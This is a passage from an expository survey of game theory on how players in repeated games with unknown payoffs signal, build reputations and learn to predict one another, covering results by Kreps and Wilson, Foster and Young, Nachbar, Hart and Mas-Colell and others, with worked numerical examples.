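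Signals and lotteries do different jobs. A signal changes Colin's belief but must leave Rowena's expected payoff the same, or she would send whichever signal paid more. A lottery can change her expected payoff but tells Colin nothing about the state. Aumann and Hart found a geometric example in which the two must alternate, with no limit on the number of steps. In a simplified reading of it, with one number for Rowena's payoff, it goes like this:

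| Step | Rowena's expected payoff | Colin's belief in A | With probability 1/2, they settle at | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1/3 | 1/3 | payoff 1/3, belief 0 | belief rises to 2/3 |
| Lottery | 1/3 | 2/3 | payoff 0, belief 2/3 | payoff rises to 2/3 |
| Signal | 2/3 | 2/3 | payoff 2/3, belief 1 | belief falls to 1/3 |
| Lottery | 2/3 | 1/3 | payoff 1, belief 1/3 | payoff falls to 1/3, and they start again |

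The players need only two steps on average. But if they had to settle by some fixed step, the last signal or lottery before it could not lead to a suitable outcome. That signal or lottery would therefore fail, then the one before it, and so on back to the first.

The players can communicate this much without lowering their payoffs only because they care solely about long-run averages. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* studies players who discount later payoffs. It derives limits on how fast equilibrium payoffs can change as the uninformed player's belief changes, and shows that only one set of payoffs for each belief satisfies these limits.

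Partial revelation matters less if Colin knows his own payoffs and is unsure only of Rowena's. Jonathan Shalev showed in 1994 that the players can then get any equilibrium payoffs in an equilibrium that reveals the state completely. Learning the state doesn't change what Colin could secure by himself, so Rowena can threaten him just as effectively after telling him. If each player knows only their own payoffs, equilibria are still equivalent to fully revealing ones, but Renault reports that an equilibrium may not exist. Any arrangement in which both players honestly announce what they know may give at least one of them a reason to lie.

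### How a small doubt can create a reputation

In the coin-toss examples, the uninformed player is very unsure of the payoffs. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that even a tiny doubt about them can change a long game. They started from Reinhard Selten's chain-store puzzle. A chain has shops in 100 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 2 there and the rival earns 0. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market, which gives the chain 0 and the rival 0.5, or start a price war, which gives the chain −1 and the rival −0.5.

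If everyone knows the payoffs, the chain can't scare off later rivals by fighting early on, although one would expect it to try. It has no reason to fight in the last town, so the last rival opens. A price war in the 99th town therefore can't deter anyone, so the rival there opens too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town, and the chain earns nothing.

Now suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the chain prefers price wars. The last rival will stay out if it puts this chance above 1/2. The rival before it will stay out if the chance is above 1/4, because an ordinary chain might also fight there to make the last rival think it likes fighting. Each additional town remaining halves this threshold, so with ten towns left it is 1/1024, just below one in a thousand. The first 91 rivals therefore stay out, and an ordinary chain earns 182. It would earn 200 if it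 could commit to fighting everywhere.

A player's commitment payoff, or Stackelberg payoff, is the most it could earn by publicly committing to one action. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) study a patient player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees what happened before. They prove that if the opponents have a small doubt about the player's payoffs, the player can secure nearly its commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

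Suppose Rowena sells bolts to a new customer every month. Each customer places a large or small order without knowing whether she will cut that batch carefully.

| | Customer: large order | Customer: small order |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: careful** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Rowena: careless** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Careless work earns Rowena 1 more than careful work, whatever the customer orders. If everyone knows this, then in one equilibrium she is careless every month, receives small orders and earns 1. If she could commit to being careful, customers would place large orders and she would earn 2.

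Suppose customers think there is one chance in a thousand that Rowena is the kind of person who is always careful. A customer places a small order only if they think she will be careful with probability 1/2 or less. If she is careful with that order, customers must at least double the probability that she is the always-careful kind. After nine doublings that probability exceeds 1/2, and small orders stop. So even if Rowena is not that kind of person, she can limit small orders to nine months by always being careful. Her discounted average payoff is then at least 1.83 if she values each month's payoff 1% less than the previous month's, and at least 1.98 if she values it 0.1% less. No equilibrium can give her less, because she always has this option.

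### Why reputations fade

Suppose customers can't see how careful Rowena was, only whether the batch was good. A batch is good 90% of the time if she is careful and 40% if she isn't. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) uses this kind of game to show that her reputation can't last. The payoffs in the bolt-seller's table come from that paper.

If customers knew her payoffs, Rowena could earn at most 1.8 per month in equilibrium, however patient she was. If they instead think there is a small chance that she is always careful, she earns nearly 2 in every equilibrium when she is patient enough, as Levine and Fudenberg showed in 1992. But that is the average she expects at the start. Cripps and colleagues prove that if she is an ordinary seller, customers almost surely find out eventually.

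Once Rowena's reputation is established, a faulty batch does it little harm. Suppose customers think there is a 50% chance that she is always careful and a 50% chance that she is an ordinary seller who is careful 98% of the time. A faulty batch lowers the probability that she is always careful only to about 48%. She can therefore be careless now and then without much harm to her reputation. But customers know this too, and over the years the extra faulty batches reveal that she is an ordinary seller.

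The proof works by contradiction. Suppose customers forever saw a real chance that Rowena was the kind of seller who is always careful. They would have to be unable to tell that kind from an ordinary seller, so they would expect careful work from both. They would then place large orders every month, and an ordinary Rowena, who could predict this, would do better by being careless. Customers would therefore be wrong to expect careful work from both, which is the contradiction.

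The two results are consistent because they take their limits in a different order. Levine and Fudenberg fix the customers' initial doubt and then make Rowena patient enough to exploit it. Cripps and colleagues fix her patience and let the game continue. Eventually the doubt becomes too small for a seller that patient to exploit, and play approaches an equilibrium of the game with known payoffs. This means her earliest customers get careful work, but later ones may not.

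A reputation can last forever if customers see exactly how careful the owner was, because a single lapse would then expose her and customers could punish it. It can also last if customers' doubt about her type is renewed from time to time. Cripps and colleagues point to models in which the long-lived player's type may change, for example because the business could be sold to a new owner without the customers knowing.

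### When nobody has a reason to hide anything

Rowena hides information because Colin or her customers would use it in ways that cost her money. In *Folk Theorems for Social Learning*, Luo and Wolitzky (2026) study the opposite case, in which many people face the same decision and nobody's choice affects anyone else's payoff. Each person has a private clue about which action is best and can see what the others do.

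In one example, the unusual action is best with probability 1/10, and each person's clue is right three times in four. Even someone whose clue favours the unusual action thinks it has only a 1/4 chance of being best. If everyone thinks only about the current round, they all choose the usual action every time, so nobody learns anything from anyone else.

A better equilibrium exists if the players are patient and numerous. A few of them, whom Luo and Wolitzky call bellwethers, act on their clues in the first round. With six bellwethers, the evidence is balanced if four choose the unusual action. Everybody else then acts on their own clue, which effectively reveals the answer. A bellwether who follows their clue can trigger this when they are undecided, and learning the answer then raises their chance of choosing correctly by 1/2. By going against their clue, they could trigger it only when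 they were already 90% sure, and would gain just 1/10. So they follow their clue even when doing so lowers their first-round payoff. With enough bellwethers, everyone does almost as well as if they had known the answer from the start.

But shared interests don't guarantee this result. Even where doing what seems best would reveal everyone's clue, Luo and Wolitzky find another equilibrium in which people who each have one of two possible clues do hardly better than they would alone. They all repeat one action for a long time, because anyone who acts on a clue too early makes the others wait longer before acting on theirs.

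## Can rational players learn to predict opponents whose payoffs they do not know?

The customers in the reputation models can learn about a seller because they know how each kind of seller would behave. Players who lack this knowledge must learn about each other's strategies directly. A strategy in a repeated game specifies an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history of play. A Bayesian player starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using, chooses a best response to those beliefs, and updates them by Bayes' rule after every round.

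### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that rational players who know their own payoffs but not their opponents' can learn to predict play accurately, and that their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem holds if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the opponents actually use.

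Suppose Rowena gives Colin's true strategy a prior probability of one in a hundred, and that strategy never randomizes. As with the bolt-seller's reputation, this probability at least doubles whenever he takes an action she had given a chance of 1/2 or less. Seven doublings would take it above 1, so he can surprise her this way at most six times.

If Colin randomizes, Rowena can't learn to predict his actions, but she can learn their probabilities. Let eₜ be the difference between the probability she gives to coarse thread in month t and the probability he actually uses, and let w be her prior probability for his true strategy. Her beliefs give every sequence of actions at least w times its true probability. This limits the expected total of her squared errors:

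E[e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …] ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

If w is one in a thousand, the limit is about 3.45. Her forecasts can then be wrong by more than 0.1 in at most about 345 months on average, however long the game lasts.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962. A player's prior must give positive probability to every event that has a positive probability of happening, but it doesn't have to single out the true strategy. Statisticians call this condition absolute continuity, and they say that when it holds, the player's beliefs merge with the truth.

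Once everyone forecasts accurately and responds optimally, play is, almost by definition, close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. Patient players may have a huge number of these equilibria, as Nachbar notes in the survey *Belief Learning*. Players also learn to predict only what actually happens. Suppose Rowena and Colin always cut fine thread, and each believes that the other would stick to fine for ever if they switched to coarse. Both may be wrong, but neither will find out because neither switches. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player does best given their beliefs and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. Levy (2014) also showed, in *Limits to Rational Learning*, that play may resemble only approximate equilibria and stay far from every exact one.

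### When only the beliefs reach equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer don't explain where a prior with a grain of truth comes from. *Bayesian Learning in Normal Form Games* (Jordan, 1990) instead assumes a common prior over payoffs. Each player knows only their own payoffs and cares only about the current round. In every round, the players follow a Bayesian equilibrium for their current beliefs, see what the others did, and update their beliefs. If the players' payoffs are independent, their beliefs about each other's actions converge with probability one to the set of Nash equilibria of the actual stage game. If the prior is also spread evenly enough, this happens whatever the payoffs are.

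Matching pennies shows what it means for beliefs to converge. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena wins 1 from Colin if the coins match, and he wins 1 from her if they don't. In the only equilibrium, each tosses a coin to decide which side to show. Now suppose each also gets a private bonus for showing heads. The bonus stays the same every month and is equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1.

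In the first month, each shows heads if their bonus is positive, so each expects the other to show heads with probability 1/2. Suppose both show heads. Each now knows that the other's bonus is between 0 and 0.1. In the second month, Rowena shows heads if her bonus is above about 0.049, and Colin does if his is above about 0.051. The probability of heads is then 51% for her and 49% for him. Every month roughly halves the range in which each bonus could lie. After ten months, Colin knows Rowena's bonus to within about 0.0002, but he still thinks she is about equally likely to show heads or tails.

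Jordan's players keep learning about each other's payoffs, but never enough to predict the other's next move. As in Harsanyi's purification theorem, their beliefs about play approach the equilibrium of the actual game, although neither player ever randomizes.

Nyarko's *Bayesian learning and convergence to Nash equilibria without common priors* drops the common prior assumption and shows that beliefs then approach only a subjective equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally to beliefs that fit what that player sees.

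### Prizes of unknown worth

In 2001, Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that no learning method, however clever, can make both players good at predicting each other's next move in games like Colin and Rowena's. They explain the idea with a version of matching pennies in which the loser buys the winner a treat.

| | Colin: heads | Colin: tails |
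|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: heads** | Colin buys Rowena an ice cream | Rowena buys Colin a coke |
| **Rowena: tails** | Rowena buys Colin a bag of chips | Colin buys Rowena a milk shake |

Neither Rowena nor Colin knows how much the other likes each treat or minds paying for it. Suppose for now that they care only about the current round, and that Colin has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, ending with heads. Rowena predicts that he will show tails next, so she shows tails. But if Colin is a good predictor too, he expects this and shows heads, which makes her prediction wrong.

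The same thing happens with any two definite plans. One player must lose, and that player would have chosen the other side if they had predicted the opponent's coin. If every treat is worth about a dollar, the loser must have given a probability of about 1/2 or less to the side the opponent was certain to show. So both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomizes.

A rational player randomizes only when both sides of the coin have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose the first ten rounds lead Colin to think that Rowena will show heads with probability 0.127. Writing u for his payoff from each outcome, he is indifferent only if

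0.127 × [u(drink coke) − u(buy ice cream)] = 0.873 × [u(eat chips) − u(buy shake)].

The first difference must be exactly 873/127 times the second, or about 6.9 times. Colin's tastes were fixed before the game began, and nothing makes them fit this forecast. If they were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy the equation is zero. Ten rounds have about a million possible histories, each leading to one forecast. Even over all rounds, the possible forecasts are countable, so the probability that Colin's tastes make him indifferent under any of them is still zero. The same is true of Rowena. Almost surely, then, neither player is ever indifferent, and at least one of them makes a bad prediction in every round.

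Foster and Young credit Jordan with an earlier version of this argument for players who care only about the current round. Patient players are harder to analyse because they could follow predictable plans that reward or punish each other. Foster and Young address this by using the payoffs' near-zero sum. Each player can secure about zero by tossing a coin in every round. If both forecast accurately, their expected payoffs must also sum to about zero, so neither can expect to earn much more than zero. But if Rowena were nearly certain to show heads in some round, Colin would know it, and he could win that round and toss a coin from then on. So accurate forecasts would require both to randomize for many rounds in a row.

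To do that for, say, a hundred rounds, Rowena must be indifferent between showing heads in all of them and showing tails in all of them. Raising her payoffs from heads makes always showing heads more attractive, so at most one value leaves her indifferent, and the chance of drawing that value is zero.

### What the theorem assumes

Foster and Young start with a two-player zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Before play begins, they add a small random error to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous distribution on an interval of width λ. Both players know the distribution, but each knows only their own payoffs. The players optimize exactly, may discount future payoffs at any rate, and base their forecasts only on the actions they have seen.

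Let pₜ be a player's forecast of the opponent's action probabilities in round t, and qₜ the probabilities that the opponent actually uses. The player learns to predict if

(1/T) · Σ |pₜ − qₜ|² → 0 as T → ∞,

where the sum runs over the first T rounds. This allows bad forecasts as long as they become rare. The theorem concludes that if λ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs somebody never learns to predict, and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium, even one of the repeated game.

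A weaker version of the result holds for any finite game whose payoffs have independent normal errors. The errors might turn the game into one where everything depends on a contest like matching pennies, so there is a positive probability, but not a certainty, that the players fail to learn to predict each other.

The theorem doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's. In the example with private bonuses, Rowena's exact bonus determines her whole sequence of coins, and Colin's prior gives each exact bonus zero probability. So w is zero, and the limit on his total error is infinite. Starting from other beliefs wouldn't help him, because the theorem covers all priors.

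### Why optimal play escapes the players' beliefs

Players may fail to predict each other even when they know all the payoffs. Nachbar (1996) explains in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that no forecasting rule works against every strategy. For any rule Rowena might use, Colin could show heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less, and tails otherwise. Her forecast would be wrong by at least 1/2 every month. She can learn to predict some strategies only by leaving others out, so she has to hope Colin isn't using one of those.

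Suppose each player is certain that the other tosses the same coin every month, and is unsure only how biased it is. They then follow a rule called fictitious play, in which each forecasts from how often the other has shown heads so far and plays a best response. Let Rowena start as if she had already seen Colin show 1.5 heads and 2 tails, and let Colin start as if he had seen her show 2 heads and 1.5 tails. With the original payoffs and no bonuses, this happens:

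| Months | Rowena shows | Colin shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | Tails | Rowena |
| 2–3 | Tails | Heads | Colin |
| 4–6 | Heads | Heads | Rowena |
| 7–10 | Heads | Tails | Colin |
| 11–15 | Tails | Tails | Rowena |

Each run is one month longer than the last. By month 5,050, Rowena has lost a hundred times in a row. The loser keeps losing because seeing the same side of the coin for months only slightly changes their estimate of the other's bias. Rowena has shown heads 51% of the time and Colin 50%, so someone who saw only the totals would think both had been tossing fair coins.

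Each player could learn to predict an opponent who really tossed coins, but neither player tosses coins. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves that this kind of mismatch is very common. In a large class of games, for any set of strategies for each player, no beliefs give the sets all three of these desirable properties: (1) if both players use strategies from their sets, each learns to predict the other; (2) each set contains a best response to its owner's beliefs; and (3) the sets are varied enough that if they include a strategy, they also include simple variations on it, such as a strategy for the opponent that always does the reverse.

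The proof gives each strategy an "evil twin". If Rowena follows a definite plan in matching pennies, Colin's evil twin always shows the opposite of what her plan prescribes. The twin is hardly more complicated than the plan, so a varied set of strategies for Colin includes it. If Rowena could learn to predict the twin, she would abandon her plan. So if her beliefs allow her to learn everything in Colin's set, her plan can't be a best response to those beliefs, and neither can any other plan in her own set. Randomizing doesn't help, because a randomized strategy is optimal only if the definite plans it mixes are optimal. For example, if each player believes that the other remembers only the last ten months, a best response requires remembering more than ten.

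The result still holds if players randomize and optimize only approximately, provided their play is close enough to optimal. But it doesn't prove that play fails to reach equilibrium. *Belief Learning* notes that variants of fictitious play do approach equilibrium in many games, although the players are wrong about how their opponents choose. Nachbar's theorem rules out a general argument that players will learn to predict each other merely because they start with an open mind.

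### Evil twins and evil geniuses

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar requires players to be able to learn too much. Suppose Rowena always cuts coarse thread in the bolts and nuts game. The evil twin of her strategy is for Colin always to cut fine, which earns her nothing. It earns Colin nothing either, so he would stop if he could predict her. Norman only requires that players can learn what happens when both play optimally, and proves that this is enough for them to get close to a Nash equilibrium.

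The problem remains in games where the twin does well out of being evil, which makes him what Norman calls an evil genius. In matching pennies, an opponent who always beats Rowena has every reason to continue. Norman compares three payoffs to tell the two kinds of game apart:

| Game | The most Rowena can secure with one fixed action | The most she gets from one fixed action if Colin best-responds to it | The lowest payoff Colin can hold her to if she best-responds to him |
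|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bolts and nuts | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Mineral springs | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Nachbar's theorem applies if the first number is below the third for every player. It therefore covers matching pennies and bolts and nuts, but not the mineral springs duopoly, where each owner has one action that is best whatever the other does. Norman's version applies only if the second number is below the third for every player. Games with this property are called MM* games. They include matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors but not bolts and nuts or most other coordination games. In MM* games, Norman proves that the conflict between learning and optimizing persists when players are impatient enough. (Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, excludes MM* games to prove that language-model agents with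 roughly Bayesian beliefs approach equilibrium.)

Norman gives two examples of successful learning in coordination games. In the first, each player knows that the other's strategy depends on at most a certain number of past rounds, and treats all such strategies as equally likely. If that number is large enough, some nearly optimal strategies of this kind lead the players to match and keep matching. The players must know the limit on memory, because without a limit new behaviour could always appear later. The second example comes from Alvaro Sandroni, whose players believe that their opponents strictly return cooperation. With suitable beliefs of this kind, Rowena and Colin would both cut coarse every month, and each would become confident that the other would too.

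These examples show that rational learning can work, but not that it is likely to. Somebody still has to give the players suitable beliefs, and giving them the ones Sandroni uses comes close to assuming the cooperation that results. Norman's argument does explain why matching pennies is so much harder than bolts and nuts. In bolts and nuts, once Rowena and Colin have matched a few times, a player who predicts the other correctly has no reason to change.

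### How far does the impossibility reach?

Foster and Young's theorem requires a continuum of possible payoffs. Young notes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* that it can fail if the payoffs come from a finite or countable set. A prior can then give positive probability to every possible opponent, which restores the grain of truth. If there were a billion possible bonuses in the earlier example, halving the possibilities each month would leave only one after about thirty months. Colin would then know Rowena's payoffs exactly, and in equilibrium both would have to start tossing their coins. But this only works if the players know the list of possible payoffs and the true payoffs are exactly on it.

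The theorem also assumes that players optimize exactly. In the second month of that example, a Rowena with a bonus of 0.06 gains only about 0.01 by showing heads instead of tails. If she optimizes exactly, she must show heads for certain, but she would lose almost nothing by tossing a coin. If players choose at random when the difference is this small, their behaviour can match others' beliefs about it, and the impossibility result need not apply.

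Young thinks a good theory of learning should relax the assumption that players are perfectly rational, rather than the assumption that they do not know one another's payoffs. There is little or no evidence that people optimize exactly, whereas a player "can hardly be expected" to know an opponent's payoffs with any precision. Foster and Young's later methods take this approach by having players test a model of the opponent, or their own behaviour, and randomly replace it.

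Relaxing the rationality assumption seems reasonable. The indifference argument depends on payoff differences that no real person would notice, so it would be odd to conclude from it that people can't learn. But relaxing the assumption gives up the original aim of deriving equilibrium from rationality alone.

Another response is to stop requiring players to forecast a particular opponent accurately. In the example with private bonuses, somebody who knows both bonuses but not the players' strategies would see what looks like equilibrium play. Nyarko argues in *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the right concept for games with incomplete information is an equilibrium of beliefs, not of "true" strategies, and that many of the paradoxes then disappear. This is enough for an economist who wants to know how often people show heads, but it is less useful to Colin, who has to bet on the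 next coin.

### Teaching instead of learning

A patient player may have a reason not to learn in the ordinary way at all. The treats example assumed at first that players ignore the future, but a player who knows that an opponent is learning can try to influence what the opponent learns. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, illustrates this with a simplified market. Two firms have a unit cost of 0.1, and the price is 10.9 minus their total output. Schipper rounds the profits and leaves each firm two possible outputs:

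| | Colin: 2.7 units | Colin: 3.6 units |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: 3.6 units** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Rowena: 5.4 units** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Rowena earns more by making 3.6, whatever Colin does. His best response is then to make 3.6 as well, so both earn 13 in the only equilibrium.

Suppose Colin uses an uncoupled rule, which ignores Rowena's payoffs, and suppose the rule leads to equilibrium in every game that has an equilibrium without randomizing. If Rowena's payoffs from making 5.4 were 17 and 14 instead of 15 and 9, she would always do better by making 5.4, and Colin's rule would have to settle on 2.7. Colin can't tell that game from the real one if Rowena acts as she would in it, so she can teach him to make 2.7. She then earns 15 instead of 13, and he earns 7.

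As in the reputation results, a patient player can secure about what she could earn by publicly committing to one action. The seller does this by always being careful, which exploits her customers' doubt about her payoffs, while Rowena exploits a learning rule that ignores her payoffs. Schipper proves that across all two-player games with an equilibrium in definite actions, teaching such a learner earns more on average than following the same rule. A rule that leads to equilibrium in all these games is therefore not a best response to itself. Players who could choose how to learn would have reason to abandon it, and it wouldn't survive evolution either.

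The result applies even to simple classes of games in which learning usually works well, including games in which each player has two actions. It also applies to learning rules that lead only to correlated equilibrium. It doesn't apply if players face only games that each can solve without considering the other's payoffs, or only games in which one outcome is best for everybody. In bolts and nuts, for example, Rowena can do no better than teach Colin to cut coarse, which is also best for him.

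People do sometimes teach. Schipper describes an experiment he ran with Peter Duersch, Albert Kolb and Jörg Oechssler, in which people played a similar market game against a computer that always gave the best response to their last choice. One participant exploited the computer by repeating a cycle of four quantities. A human opponent might also try to teach. If Rowena and Colin both made 5.4 units, each hoping the other would give way, the price would fall to 0.1 and neither would earn anything.

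## Can simple learning rules reach equilibrium without knowing the others' payoffs?

Players who give up on predicting each other can still adjust their behaviour as they play. One way is to follow a rule that doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs, called an uncoupled rule. Fictitious play is an example. A completely uncoupled rule depends only on the player's own past actions and the payoffs they brought, so the player doesn't even need to know that there are other players.

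### Three players who want to differ

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem of 2003 is about rules that adjust strategies continuously. Write xᵢ for player i's current mixed strategy, x for the list of everyone's, and uᵢ for player i's payoffs. The rules have the form

rate of change of xᵢ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where Fᵢ is smooth, meaning continuously differentiable. They are uncoupled because the only payoffs in the formula are player i's own. The theorem also requires stability, in the sense that strategies return to equilibrium exponentially fast after any small disturbance. Hart and Mas-Colell consider only games with a single Nash equilibrium, which ought to be the easiest. If the players knew all the payoffs, they could work out the equilibrium and move straight towards it. But no uncoupled rule of this kind leads to equilibrium in every such game.

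One of their proofs uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Rowena, Colin and a third player, Mattie, each show heads or tails. Rowena earns 1 if her coin differs from Colin's, Colin earns 1 if his differs from Mattie's, and Mattie earns 1 if hers differs from Rowena's. Each earns 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

Suppose Mattie earns 1.5 instead of 1 when she shows heads and Rowena shows tails. Mattie is then indifferent only if Rowena shows heads with probability 0.6, so the only equilibrium has Rowena at 0.6 and the other two still at 1/2. A rule that leads to equilibrium must keep Rowena at 0.6 once all three players are at these probabilities. But Rowena's own payoffs haven't changed, so her rule hasn't either. She must therefore stay at 0.6 in the original game too whenever the other two are at 1/2.

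Other changes to Mattie's payoff give the same result for every probability near 1/2. So if Rowena drifts away from 1/2 while the others stay there, her rule does not bring her back. The same is true of Colin and Mattie.

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that shows how each player's rate of change responds to each player's strategy. Its diagonal entries show how each player's rate of change responds to their own strategy, so here they are all zero. Near the equilibrium, any disturbance is a combination of patterns that grow or shrink exponentially. The growth rates add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero, so they cannot all be negative, as stability requires.

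A similar argument shows that near the equilibrium Rowena can respond only to Colin, Colin only to Mattie, and Mattie only to Rowena. Suppose each player lowers their probability of heads at a rate equal to the excess over 1/2 of the player they respond to. If all three show heads slightly too often, they all show fewer and the excess fades. But if only Rowena does, Mattie shows fewer heads, Colin responds to Mattie by showing more, and Rowena responds to Colin by showing fewer. She overshoots 1/2, and the swings double in size every 1.4 units of time.

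Hart and Mas-Colell's proof does not depend on what the players want. Since the 1960s, theorists had shown that various learning rules fail to reach equilibrium, but in all of those rules players try, roughly speaking, to raise their own payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem applies equally to players who are generous, spiteful or confused, because the only obstacle to equilibrium is that the players don't know one another's payoffs.

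The proof does not work if one player's payoffs can be worked out from another's. In a two-player zero-sum game, any change in Colin's payoffs also changes Rowena's, so her rule can respond to it. Uncoupled rules reach equilibrium in these games and in two-player potential games, where a single function changes by exactly the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player changes action. In the simplest potential games, both players get the same payoff in every outcome, so each knows the other's payoffs from their own.

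### Regret matching

Uncoupled rules can do more if the goal is a correlated equilibrium. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) describes one such rule, called regret matching. After each round, a player looks back at every round in which they took the action they just took. For each alternative, they add up how much more they would have earned by taking it in those rounds, and divide by the total number of rounds so far. The result, if positive, is their regret for that alternative. They switch to each alternative with a probability proportional to its regret, and otherwise repeat their last action.

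The table follows Rowena through six rounds of Jordan's game. Her chance of switching is half her regret. (Any fraction below one would do, since she must always have some chance of staying put.)

| Round | Rowena | Colin | Her payoff | Average gain from the other side | Chance that she switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Heads | Heads | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Tails | Heads | 1 | −0.33 | 0 |
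| 4 | Tails | Tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Tails | Tails | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 6 | Tails | Tails | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

After round 2 she happened to switch. After round 4 she had won once and lost once with tails, so she had no regret and stayed. After two more losses she had only a weak reason to switch.

If everyone follows this rule, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution ψ over combinations of actions such that, for every player i and every pair of actions j and k,

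Σ ψ(s) · [uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0.

The sum runs over the combinations s in which player i takes action j, and s₋ᵢ is what the others do in s. The condition means that a player told to take action j can't gain by taking k instead.

In Jordan's game, suppose a mediator picks at random one of the six combinations in which the three coins don't all match, and privately tells each player what to show. If Rowena is told heads, three combinations are possible, and Colin shows tails in two of them, so she does best to obey. Each player earns 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 in the Nash equilibrium.

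We can see why regret matching works by replacing ψ(s) in the condition with the share of past rounds in which the players chose s. The left side is then the average gain that Rowena calculates, so if nobody has any regret, the record of play is a correlated equilibrium by definition. Each condition involves only one player's payoffs, so the players can satisfy all of them without knowing anyone else's. A Nash equilibrium would also require the players' choices to be independent, but the players are all responding to the same history. Hart and Mas-Colell joke that there may be a "Coordination Conservation Law", by which coordination must appear either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it.

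Why regrets shrink is easiest to see in a variant of the rule. Suppose Rowena's regret is 0.3 for having shown heads instead of tails, and 0.1 for having shown tails instead of heads. She shows heads with probability 1/4, so that 1/4 × 0.3 equals 3/4 × 0.1. The expected changes in her two regrets, weighted by 0.3 and 0.1, then cancel out whatever the others do. Her average regrets therefore shrink to zero by Blackwell's approachability theorem, which Colin used earlier against an informed Rowena. This variant works however the others play, whereas the guarantee for the simpler rule in the table requires everyone to use it.

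Players' choices may never settle down. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, simulated regret matching in matching pennies. The long-run average of play approached equilibrium, but averages over 200 rounds stayed away from it for long periods.

Talebi also describes a completely uncoupled version. Rowena can't calculate what tails would have earned in the rounds when she showed heads, so she estimates it from the rounds when she did show tails, adjusting for how likely she was to show each side. The record of play still approaches the correlated equilibria.

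An even simpler rule compares a player's total payoff with what the player would have earned by playing each action in every round. Young explains that this leads to a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing to one action *before* hearing what the mediator recommends. With only two actions the sets are the same, but with three they can differ a great deal. Suppose Rowena and Colin could also make a botched part, which fits nothing and loses its maker 1. Half the time both cut coarse, 40% of the time both cut fine, and 10% of the time both botch the job. Each earns 1.3 on average, while always cutting coarse would earn 1, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to botch a part would refuse.

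This makes coarse correlated equilibrium a weak prediction. Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour can convert any rule with the weaker guarantee into one that leads to correlated equilibrium.

### Finding a Nash equilibrium by accident

Players can find a Nash equilibrium by trying actions at random until they reach one. But no player can tell when they have reached it, because each knows only whether their own action is a best response.

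*Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) uses a small example to show that remembering only the last round isn't enough to reach equilibrium. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies for a prize of 1, but either may pass. A player who passes alone loses, and if both pass, both get the prize. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is the one where both pass.

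Suppose Rowena has just won. For all she knows, Colin's payoffs make the present outcome the game's only equilibrium, so a rule that always leads to equilibrium must have her repeat her action. Only the loser can change. If the loser passes, he loses again, and again only he can change. Unless they start by both passing, they never get there. (This example relies on ties between payoffs, but Hart and Mas-Colell give one with three players that doesn't.)

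Remembering two rounds is enough to reach equilibrium. If no player changed action between the last two rounds and a player's own action was a best response to the others' actions, that player repeats it. Otherwise, the player picks an action at random. Once an equilibrium has come up twice in a row, everybody repeats it forever. From any other position, there is some chance of this happening within three rounds, so it must happen eventually. In the bolts and nuts game, it takes ten rounds on average.

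In Hart and Mas-Colell's rule for mixed equilibria, players divide the game into blocks of many rounds. A player repeats the last block if it was identical to the one before and the player's own mix of actions in it was nearly a best response to the others' mixes. The long-run frequencies then settle close to a Nash equilibrium, but the equilibrium can be an odd one. In matching pennies, the players might keep alternating between both showing heads and both showing tails. Each shows heads half the time, so each player's mix is a best response to the other's, even though the player who wants the coins to match wins every round.

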